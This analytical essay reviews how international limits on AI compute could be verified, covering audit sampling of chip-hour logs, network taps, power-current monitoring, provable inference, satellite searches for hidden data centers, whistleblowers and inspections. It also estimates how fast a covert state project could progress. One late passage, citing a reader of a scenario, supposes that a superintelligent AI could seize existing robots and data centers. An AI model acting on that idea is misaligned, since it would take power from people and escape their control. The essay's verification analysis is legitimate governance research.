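The simplest evidence is a company's own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job on its chips, including who started it and how many chip-hours it used. A job that occupies 100 chips for 10 hours uses 1,000 chip-hours. Staff and AI classifiers would separate the jobs that improve AI capabilities from the rest, such as serving customers or screening for misuse. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In one example, a company under no limit uses 66% of its compute on capabilities and leaves 7% idle.

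A company could hide forbidden work in chip-hours missing from its log. A company with 1 million H100e has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. At the realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 694 million chip-hours, or 7.9% of the total. To rule out such a run, an auditor has to account for more than 92% of the company's chip-hours. For a company with 5 million H100e, the requirement is 98.4%. Monitoring therefore has its own coverage threshold, even if the verifier knows where every chip is. The example company lists 7% of its chip-hours as idle, which is close to the smaller company's limit of 7.9%, and an auditor would want independent evidence that those chips were idle.

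A company can also log the hours accurately but mislabel the work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would still slow AI progress if companies reframed their projects to get around it. Counting everything an AI company does would be safest, but a cap would then also restrict safety research and customer service, so they settle for a narrower definition that errs toward counting harmless work as capabilities research.

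The logs have to cover experiments as well as large training runs. Lifland warns that if a rule delayed only the training runs, researchers would keep improving their algorithms, and progress could jump once the runs resumed.

### A 6% error under a 20% limit

Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would pressure companies to manipulate the numbers. Executives could lie, or employees could deceive their leadership. Research could also move to another company's computers or appear under a different label without anyone telling an outright lie. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure.

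It is unclear what the headline figure of 6% is a percentage of. The disclosures express each activity as a share of the company's total compute, so the figure most naturally means that up to 6% of the total could be research that the auditor fails to count. Under a rule limiting capabilities research to 20% of compute, a company could then report 20% and use 26%. If the error were instead 6% of the reported research, the true share would be about 21.2%. A verifier would be wise to plan for the larger error.

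| Limit on capabilities research | Possible true share, if 6% of all compute escapes | Research beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% more than allowed |
| 15% | 21% | 40% more |
| 10% | 16% | 60% more |
| 0% (a halt) | 6% | all of it |

A 20% limit would still achieve most of the intended reduction if a company used 26% instead. A company that had spent 66% of its compute on capabilities would have cut that share by 40 percentage points instead of 46. The extra 30% of research compute would also be small compared with the sixfold difference in compute that Rhodium Group projects between the United States and China.

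The same auditing error would be much more dangerous under a halt, which might not be able to tolerate it as a cap could. A company with 2 million H100e could hide work equivalent to 120,000 of them running full time, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight months.

The 6% is an estimate for a system that is still a proposal. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate on their blog that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, but they also say there that they aren't very confident in any given detail of the plan.

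### How many records to check

Auditors who can't examine every job have to take a sample. If a company has N job records, D of them are bad and the auditors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^D.

This is a rearranged version of the IAEA's formula for nuclear containers. The table applies it to a company with 1,000 records and assumes that auditors recognise any bad record they examine.

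| Bad records among 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one, 100 checked | Chance of finding at least one, 300 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | over 99% | over 99% |

Auditors who sample jobs will probably catch a company that disguises many small ones, but they will probably miss a company that puts all its forbidden work into a single enormous job. This is a serious weakness because a large training run can be a single job. Auditors can fix it by always checking the largest jobs and sampling the rest.

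A cheater could split the work into pieces below the cutoff. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, proposes ways for cloud companies to detect this. Splitting also creates more records for auditors to find. If a forbidden run becomes 100 small jobs and auditors check a tenth of all small jobs, they are almost certain to check at least one from the run. They might not recognise it, since a fragment of a training run can look like an ordinary experiment. If they recognised only one in ten of the fragments they checked, their chance of catching the cheater would be 63%.

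Auditors could also pick jobs in proportion to the compute they use, so that a job ten times as large is ten times as likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects chosen this way from the work that supposedly doesn't improve capabilities. If 5% of that compute went to forbidden research, 30 independent picks would have a 79% chance of including some of it, however many jobs it was split into. If only 1% did, the chance would be 26%.

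Regular sampling is much better at exposing a long research program than a short burst of work, because each disclosure is another chance to detect it. With a new sample every two weeks, forbidden work that took 1% of the compute for six months would show up at least once with 98% probability. If the work lasted only a month, the probability would be 45%.

### From recorded traffic to a verdict

These checks start from the company's own records. A rival state would have to consider that the company and its government might be falsifying them together. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya, assumes this and proposes evidence the operator can't produce alone. The proposal relies on hashes, short fingerprints computed from data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can work backward from the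 hash to the data or, in practice, find different data that give the same hash.

In the proposed system, a customer's request to an AI model would go through these steps:

1. The request enters a group of servers through a cable fitted with a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The model's reply leaves the same way, mixed in with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap converts the traffic into hashes and sends them to both sides. The operator recomputes them to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
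3. The operator keeps the original data on site and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data into an auditing facility inside the data center, which has no open connection to the outside.
5. Each side has its own trusted computer there. Both check the data against the hashes and have the job run again. The machine that repeats the work doesn't receive the original answer, so it can't simply copy it.
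6. Software then checks whether the job was training or ordinary use, whether the model was on an approved list, and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose. The two computers compare verdicts, and a short result leaves the facility only if they agree.

Both sides can use the facility even though neither trusts the other's chips. It also limits the exposure of secrets, because the verifier normally learns only that the sampled hashes passed.

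If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the test. A repeated job that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. The operator may have lied about the job, but the equipment may also be faulty, and even working chips can round numbers differently. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it screened 5 million and one in 100,000 failed for technical reasons, the parties would have 50 mismatches to explain every day. Treating every mismatch as cheating would wreck the agreement, but if the parties dismissed them all, a real cheater could easily blame a technical failure. The draft says the parties need an agreed procedure for telling cheating from technical failures, but it doesn't supply one.

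A cheater who wants to stay hidden has to avoid detection every time, which favors the verifier. The operator also can't change the records once the verifier has the hashes, so inspectors could recheck old jobs with better software and might catch cheating that went undetected at first.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for tapping the links between a data center and the outside world. The device should make it infeasible to get the results of a forbidden computation out unnoticed, though it wouldn't directly stop the computation itself. This depends on the taps covering every link. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which one unrecorded link running at 100 gigabits per second could carry out in 80 seconds. Taps on 99 of a data center's 100 links would therefore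 provide little assurance if the operator controlled the last one.

Verification inside declared data centers does come close to working only at near-complete coverage, but that coverage may be achievable. A building has a limited number of cables, and guards can watch who goes in and out, whereas a verifier searching a whole country for hidden chips has no complete list to work from. The design assumes that somebody else will provide the physical security and deal with undeclared compute.

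Cankaya's draft also argues that evidence should identify each job, because totals, such as the share of compute spent on training, reveal too little about whether an operator is following the rules. Dean and Larsen's disclosures consist mainly of totals. Totals are enough to check compliance with a 20% cap on research, provided the auditor can trust the labels, but a ban on particular models or uses requires evidence about individual jobs.

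### Power readings

A power sensor sits outside the chip and doesn't have to read any confidential data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws can reveal what kind of work it is doing. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while a chip sat idle, trained models or ran finished ones. He trained a statistical model on the idle periods and the ordinary use of models, which represented permitted work. The model flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating.

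The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm over 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but the rate would matter in a large data center. If each of 100,000 chips had a sensor that raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing behavior together, as happens in a large training run. It is unknown whether the method would work as well on thousands of chips, against a state that has had years to practice evading it.

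The reference recording is another weak point. When Kimpson left idle periods out of it, the alarm stayed on for almost all of the idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator was already training a model during the recording, the monitor could treat training as normal and miss it later. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. With a reliable recording, power sensors could help confirm that the chips a company listed as idle were idle.

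### What was ready in late 2026

The scheme that Harack and colleagues thought states could have working within a few years needs special-purpose monitoring devices and a data center that both sides have verified. In 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending building a "fully verifiable data center". The network device that Cankaya and colleagues described in April was only a design, but they estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

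Cryptographic proof made faster progress. In November, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which AI model produced a particular reply. An operator who had secretly substituted a forbidden model could not produce a valid proof for the approved one. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request, or several hundred words, took about 17 seconds. Creating proofs had an overhead of about 72 times the normal computation per chip, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load.

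Random sampling would make that cost bearable. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7–9% to the computing bill. If an operator used a forbidden model for 10,000 replies, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, but with only 100 replies the chance would fall to about 10%. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could become one of several tools for checking limits on the pace of AI. However, the proofs can't reveal what a chip did in hours for which the operator declared no replies.

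In an update, Cankaya calls the draft system already outdated and reports having underestimated how soon proofs of this kind would be practical. These proofs could replace the auditing facility, the most cumbersome part of the design. Ways of capturing evidence that are less invasive than network taps also look promising.

Most of this progress concerns inference, the use of finished models. Network taps can monitor inference in groups of a few hundred chips, but monitoring training might require treating the whole cluster as one group. Researchers have therefore become more interested in verifying that data centers run only approved, finished models, which would be enough to verify a pause on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying only on this approach. Verifying training is harder, but it would let states allow some training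 within agreed limits.

States could still agree to a pause without these tools, but they would give up more. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better monitoring would let the data centers switch back on. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company limited to 20%, serving customers takes 51% of the compute, and a shutdown would stop that work as well as the forbidden research.

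## Inspections, intelligence and the search for hidden sites

Monitoring equipment is no help in a data center the verifier doesn't know about. To find one, somebody has to notice its heat, construction, electricity use or purchases, or hear about it from a person who knows. Five of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe can do this without the suspected state's permission: remote sensing (mostly satellites), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. The three that rely on people (whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence) are best suited to an undeclared site. The other three use devices in or beside the chips, which a cheater would have no reason to install. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

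### What satellite images can reveal

A data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment often reveals the site. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this sign fades as sites get smaller.

| Size of site (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
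| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings have them |

The 10,000 chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 m², and a row of cooling towers would be unusual beside a building that small. The 100 chips would fit in a shipping container.

The best measurement comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), software that identifies data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test didn't involve deliberate concealment. If a state is trying to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule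 out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal.

Analysts often start with a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers read about them, searched images of the area and quickly recognised the company's buildings. Some sites never make the news. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI warning that it will miss the most obscure ones, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site just under 100 MW could hold about 70,000 H100s.

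Images also give only a rough idea of a site's size. Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment, but the true cooling capacity can be half or double the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. A site that appears to have 50 MW of cooling might therefore support from 18,000 to 71,000 H100s.

### Hiding under water or in plain sight

A cheater could try to put the heat where satellites can't see it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed, in 75 to 100 sealed pods that together draw 150–200 MW. The water above would warm by roughly

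ΔT = P / (C × v × w × d).

P is the heat released, C is the heat that one cubic meter of seawater absorbs per degree (about 4 million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster, and d is the depth of the layer the heat mixes into. If a cluster 100 meters wide releases 200 MW into a layer 10 meters deep, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the warming to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. In a calm lake the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a lake would be a poor hiding place.

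Underwater microphones might do slightly better. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a sensor could pick that up from about 5 to 20 kilometers away. But that range falls mostly within the 22 kilometers of sea that a coastal state controls, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum.

The project would be easiest to spot during construction. It would need a power cable from the shore, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay one that large. Repairs would be another weak point. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and many common faults need a technician to fix them by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could do it, at great cost, but would probably prefer a mine or a building disguised as an ordinary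 factory. Trucks and workers attract no attention at a factory, and a mine can have its own power supply.

Monitoring construction doesn't help if the cheater finished building before the monitoring began. Archived satellite images can show some of that earlier construction, provided analysts know which building to look up.

### Electricity and purchases

A data center uses a lot of power at a nearly constant rate. Analysts who know its power draw can estimate how much computation it could perform. A 10 MW site stands out in a utility's records, but so do smelters, paper mills and chip plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average mine's 75 MW could power more than 50,000 H100s, so a cheater might pose as a miner. A site below 1 MW would be one of a very large number of ordinary commercial customers.

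Foreign analysts also need access to the utility's electricity records. If the utility belongs to the government they suspect, they would have to rely on spies to get them. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records at all.

Ten thousand imported chips can leave the same customs and bank records whether they end up in one building or ten. An unexplained rise in a region's chip imports would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show where the chips were. More than two years after American officials began investigating Megaspeed, the location of some of its chips was still in dispute. Nobody has published a measured detection rate for either kind of record.

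### The people who know

The people who build and run a hidden site have to keep it secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that leaks become more likely as a project grows more important and more people know about it. If each of n people independently has a chance q of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, a project with 500 people has a 39% chance of a leak in one year and 78% in three. With 50 people, the figures are 5% and 14%. A project that uses AI for most of its research could manage with fewer people.

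The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and may be far too high for a closed state. If the Soviet germ-weapons program employed an average of 10,000 people from 1975 until a defector exposed it in 1989, it had one such defection in 140,000 person-years. At that rate, a 500-person project would have about a 1% chance of exposure in three years. This is a single case, and AI engineers probably have more foreign contacts than Soviet microbiologists did, but it suggests that a large staff doesn't guarantee a leak.

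An agreement could try to raise q. MIRI proposes rewards and safe harbor for researchers who report secret work. Wasil and colleagues point to the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. A state could stop its engineers from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give everyone a chance to talk without having to ask for one.

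Inspectors can interview only the people they know about, and a covert project would give its staff job titles that hide their work. Inspectors could also look for AI researchers who leave well-known labs for obscure employers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found this kind of employment monitoring in only two.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, break into computers and intercept messages without permission, but other governments can't easily check what they find. An article in a CIA journal, *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood analysts with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more valuable. AI might also help a state predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet those sources. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three people-based layers as unclear.

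### Routine visits and challenge inspections

On routine visits, inspectors can compare the chips in a declared data center with its inventory and find any that aren't listed. They could also stay permanently, as inspectors did at certain missile facilities under the first START treaty. Neither arrangement gives them access to undeclared buildings.

A challenge inspection can find a hidden cluster, but inspectors have to pick the right building. Once inside, they should recognise a cluster of almost any size. Suppose 10,000 buildings in a country could hold a hidden cluster and the agreement allows 20 challenge inspections a year. If inspectors chose buildings at random, they would have a 0.2% chance of finding it each year. If intelligence had narrowed the list to 50 buildings, the chance would be 40%. The agreement could also let inspectors search a whole area, which would help if an informant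 knew the town but not the building. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, allows inspections covering up to 1,000 square kilometres.

Short-notice inspections work best against large sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s fills 12,500 servers if each holds eight chips, and nobody could remove them all in a few days without attracting attention. But a truck could take away a container with 100 chips overnight.

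The accused state might also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that the other parties could then presume the state is hiding a violation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. That would deter stalling, but it could also punish a state that is protecting an unrelated secret, as Iraq partly was before 2003.

### How weak checks add up

A well-hidden site could escape any one of these checks. The main reply to the threshold argument is that a covert project has to escape all of them, for as long as it lasts. Wasil and colleagues compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If k independent checks have chances p₁ to pₖ of finding the project, the chance that at least one succeeds is

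P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ).

Four independent checks that each catch 30% of violations together catch 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The first adds 30 percentage points and the fourth adds 10. If verification worked only at near-complete coverage, the last part of the coverage would bring most of the benefit.

The chance of discovery also accumulates over time, so a chance of m each month becomes 1 − (1 − m)ᵗ after t months.

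| Chance of discovery each month | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 30% | 45% |
| 3% | 17% | 31% | 67% | 84% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 98% | over 99% |

The two effects also combine. Four checks, each with a 1% chance of finding a project in any month, would together have a 76% chance of finding it within three years, compared with 30% for one check alone. But a project that needs only six months would usually go undetected.

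Finding nothing is then evidence of compliance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is running a covert project. If its checks had a 76% chance of finding such a project and found nothing, the chance that the project exists falls to about 6%, even though the government has not looked everywhere.

Adding checks also adds false alarms. If each of four checks has a 5% chance each year of wrongly flagging a complying state, that state has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 46% chance within three years.

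### When the checks fail together

The formulas assume that the checks are independent, but they often won't be when the cheater is a state, because the same government can control the power company's records, the engineers' passports and the inspectors' access. Suppose half of all cheaters are careful enough that each check has only a 5% chance of catching them, while the other half are careless and each check has a 55% chance. The average is still 30% per check, but four checks together now catch 57% of cheaters instead of 76%. They catch only 19% of the careful ones, who are probably the most dangerous. If a government thought there was a 20% chance that a careful rival was cheating, and the four checks found nothing, it could lower that estimate only to 17%.

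Some checks also depend on one another, so an inspection that needs a satellite image to direct it doesn't add a separate chance of detection. If the images revealed 30% of sites and inspectors reached and confirmed 80% of those, the two checks together would catch 24%.

Waiting may help less than the table suggests. If a site went unnoticed during construction, next month's satellite image will probably show the same ordinary-looking warehouse. Suppose half of all covert projects are hidden too well ever to be found, and the others each have a 6% chance of discovery per month. The average monthly chance starts at 3%, but the chance of discovery within three years is 45%, instead of the 67% that a constant 3% would give, and it never exceeds 50%. Waiting helps more when circumstances change, such as when an engineer quarrels with a manager, a broken part needs replacing, or a spy moves into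 a better position.

Splitting a project into smaller sites can weaken several checks. A single site with 100,000 H100e would be easy to spot from above, but a hundred sites with 1,000 each might all pass for ordinary buildings. Splitting helps the cheater only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. If inspectors had a 60% chance of finding the single site and a 1% chance of finding each small one, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the hundred, so splitting would leave the cheater slightly worse off. If the chance per site were 0.1%, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 10%. Finding one site also might not expose the others. MIRI expects inspectors to look for network traffic that links the sites, but says a cheater could disguise it with private connections and misleading data.

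The reply's biggest weakness is that its inputs are mostly guesses. It assumes a 30% detection rate for whistleblowers and a 3% monthly rate for intelligence agencies, but nobody has measured either. Clymer's test and the underwater calculations concern particular physical signs, so neither gives the odds that a whole verification system would find a covert project.

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate something closer to that. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before a deal, could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US government unambiguous evidence. That range is an 80% interval, and its top is fourteen times its bottom. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A government could reasonably use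 such figures to compare monitoring plans, but it shouldn't treat 76% as a measured safety margin.

### Searching for sites or tracking chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's figures support Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips over searching for sites. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, while public information links 78% to an owner. The comparison is a little unfair to site searches, since Epoch AI was looking only for the biggest and most visible facilities. But chip tracking also loses less of its effectiveness as the dangerous amount of compute shrinks, because a site with a thousand chips is much harder to find than one with a million, while a factory can record every chip with equal ease.

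Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless think that the search for hidden sites determines whether verification succeeds. A registry can't reveal chips that were never on it, and if officials falsified the opening count, later paperwork might match it perfectly. Satellite images and informants provide evidence from outside the registry. But because progress in detection may be harder, Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that most research should go into it.

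Scher and Thiergart also describe a registry of data centers that would make searching easier. It would include data centers without AI chips that an owner could convert. They suggest a threshold of 1 MW, or about 1,000 H100s, which would cover thousands to tens of thousands of sites. They think states could set up the registry in less than a year, though they have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates. Inspectors who found a large data center missing from the registry could establish a violation without proving what its chips were doing.

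A search can be valuable even if it misses most small sites, because it limits how many chips a cheater can safely put in one place. Suppose a registry's opening count misses 330,000 H100e. In one building, they would draw about 460 MW, far above the level at which satellite images become useful. To keep no more than 10,000 H100e at any site, the cheater would need at least 33 sites, and to keep no more than 1,000, at least 330. Each site would need power, cooling, network links and people who know what is inside.

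## What a hidden project could achieve before discovery

With 500,000 hidden H100e, a state could break the proposed training limits within weeks. At a realistic speed, the cluster would match the largest training runs of late 2026 in 9 to 19 days and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. An agreement that has to prevent every run of that size would have to keep any state from hiding that many chips. But the case for near-complete coverage depends on a cheater being able to gain a decisive lead, and a single training run is unlikely to provide one.

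Developers improve AI by running many experiments and keeping what works. A covert project needs chips for the experiments, time to run them, and researchers to design them. It can also use ideas from published research and copy any finished models it can get. Chip coverage measures only the chips, so it can stay the same while a covert project speeds up.

### The estimate of a decade or more

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed public analysis of a covert project, as part of its scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. In one branch, China violates the deal with a hidden stock of about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, around half of them used for AI research, so the hidden stock is 0.25% of the world's AI compute and equal to 0.5% of the compute used for AI research.

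Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the reasoning in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The team imagined a site underneath a hydroelectric power station, worked out how much power it would need and how smuggled chips would get there, and estimated how fast its AI would improve. Kokotajlo concluded the project would be too slow to beat open projects within a couple of years, but could achieve a great deal over decades.

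The calculation depends on how much a shortage of chips slows an intelligence explosion, a period when AI does most AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, gives a best guess that ten times less compute makes the explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If every further factor of ten has the same effect, a project with R times less compute than a leading lab takes longer by a factor of

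R^0.78.

Replying to a critic in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member says the covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal. By the formula, it would progress about 14 times more slowly than they did. Kokotajlo gives the example of a leading lab that is one year from superintelligence in 2029. A covert project starting from the same point would need about 14 years, which fits the team's estimate of more than a decade.

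The result depends heavily on the size of the hidden stock. The table is based on the assumption that the leading lab has 15 million H100e and would need one year.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Compute disadvantage | Time needed, best guess | Time needed, using the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 10 times | 6 years | 3.5–8 years |
| 500,000 | 30 times | 14 years | 6–22 years |
| 150,000 | 100 times | 36 years | 12–64 years |

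The top row matters because, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project post, the team's median estimate of what a competent Chinese effort could divert is 1.5 million H100e. A team member replied that this figure doesn't yet account for detection. If nobody detected the diversion, the cheater in this example would need about six years, perhaps as few as three and a half.

Chip failures would slow the project further. One reader of the scenario thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would be a serious problem for a cheater who couldn't replace them. Even if only a tenth failed each year, by this formula the project with 500,000 H100e would complete only about 12 of the 14 years' work and never finish. The project with 1.5 million would finish in about eight years instead of six.

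In the same reply to the critic, the team gives an overall estimate of a 10% chance that a covert project would reach top-expert-dominating AI ("TED-AI") undetected before 2040. TED-AI is better than the best human experts but well short of superintelligence. In the scenario, the legal projects reach that level in the mid-2030s and then pause, so the danger is that a covert project would keep going. The team puts the chance that the deal will collapse or badly weaken by then much higher, at around 50%.

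These numbers come from a model that nobody can test against a real intelligence explosion. The team that produced them also recommends the deal, which could bias its estimates in the deal's favor, though it still reports a 10% chance of failure by this route alone. The team says its largest source of uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown is how fast AI software is improving now.

### If a small project turned out to be fast

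Kokotajlo argues that if a covert project could build superintelligence in two years with a small stock of chips, the leading labs could do it in a few months with their much larger clusters. By the formula above, a lab with 30 times as much compute would need less than two months. On this argument, people who worry about a hidden project with 100,000 chips should worry even more about the race already under way.

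That is a good argument for wanting an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be safe. The legal labs would have more compute, but they would have promised not to use it for an intelligence explosion. Their speed would help only if somebody discovered the covert project early enough for them to catch up or for governments to shut it down. A covert project that took two years could succeed under an agreement, even though the legal labs could have finished in two months.

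A small project's progress could also accelerate. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. A project that halves the compute it needs for a given result can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the first halving takes a year and each one requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the intervals would total four years. If each halving instead required 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second would take 15 months and the third about 19, so progress would slow.

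This example assumes that the project needs only AI researchers. They also need chips for their experiments, and running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. The more that progress depends on large experiments, the more plausible the estimate of a decade is. If AI researchers could make most of their discoveries by thinking harder or running small tests, the estimate could be much too long.

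A covert project might try to get around the shortage by using the expert-level AIs that legal companies offer to customers. The team expects monitoring of those systems to make it very hard to use them secretly for AI research, so the project would have to run its own AI researchers on its hidden chips.

Even a finished AI might not give its owner power immediately. Another reader of the AI Futures Project scenario argued that a superintelligent AI would normally have to build robots, factories and drones, which other countries would notice and could bomb. But the reader pointed out that the scenario's world is already full of robots and data centers, so the AI could try to seize some of these instead.

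A hidden project could gain some advantages without building factories. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that leading AI models were beginning to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. In 2025 the company XBow had found more software vulnerabilities than any human on a leaderboard for people who report them. A state could use a covert model to break into a rival's networks long before it had anything close to superintelligence. The estimate of a decade is for a decisive advantage, so an agreement that also aims to prevent this kind of harm has much less time to detect a hidden project.

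### Published algorithms speed up the cheater too

An algorithm that makes training ten times more efficient helps a cheater roughly as much as having ten times as many chips. By the formula, it would make the 500,000-chip project six times faster and cut its 14 years to less than two and a half, even if inspectors lost track of no additional chips. With a 3% chance of discovery each month, the chance of catching the project before it finished would fall from over 99% to 57%.

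For this reason, the AI Futures Project wants legal AI to improve mainly through more compute. A covert project gains nothing directly when legal labs train a better model by using ten times as many chips, but it can also use a better algorithm that they develop. The AI Futures Project also asks for research on how to encourage methods that work only at large scale, because those methods would help legal projects but not a small hidden one.

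A covert project could use ordinary companies' research, because the deal requires companies to publish how they train their models. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The two presidents argue and then agree to ban the technique, but the early results are already public by then. A covert project would ignore the ban and could end up as the only one developing the method.

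Publication does help verification, because outsiders can see what legal companies are doing and a company has less reason to look for a new algorithm if its competitors will get it immediately. A reader questioned whether this weaker incentive would slow research much, since the first company to use a discovery still gains something. Another commenter said that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, has accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. A critic of the plan doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because they would be understaffed and would have to negotiate every ban with other countries.

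The formula can give a rough estimate of how much published algorithmic improvements would help a covert project with 500,000 H100e, assuming that all of them reach the project and count as extra chips. Without them, the project needs 14 years. It needs seven if algorithms become ten times more efficient over a decade, and three if they become three times more efficient every year. This may overstate the effect, since the sixfold slowdown already allows for some discoveries the project would make itself. Still, the estimate of a decade or more seems to depend on a regime that controls algorithms as well as chips.

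An entirely new method could shorten the time even more. One reader calculated that if a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1.5 million H100e could do the arithmetic of at least 1.5 million brains. A method as efficient as the brain would therefore make even a small hidden stock extremely dangerous. A team member replied in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that sudden breakthroughs that need far less compute than the leading models seem to be rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests the problem is hard. The team member would worry more if there were some reason to expect much more effort on the problem under the deal.

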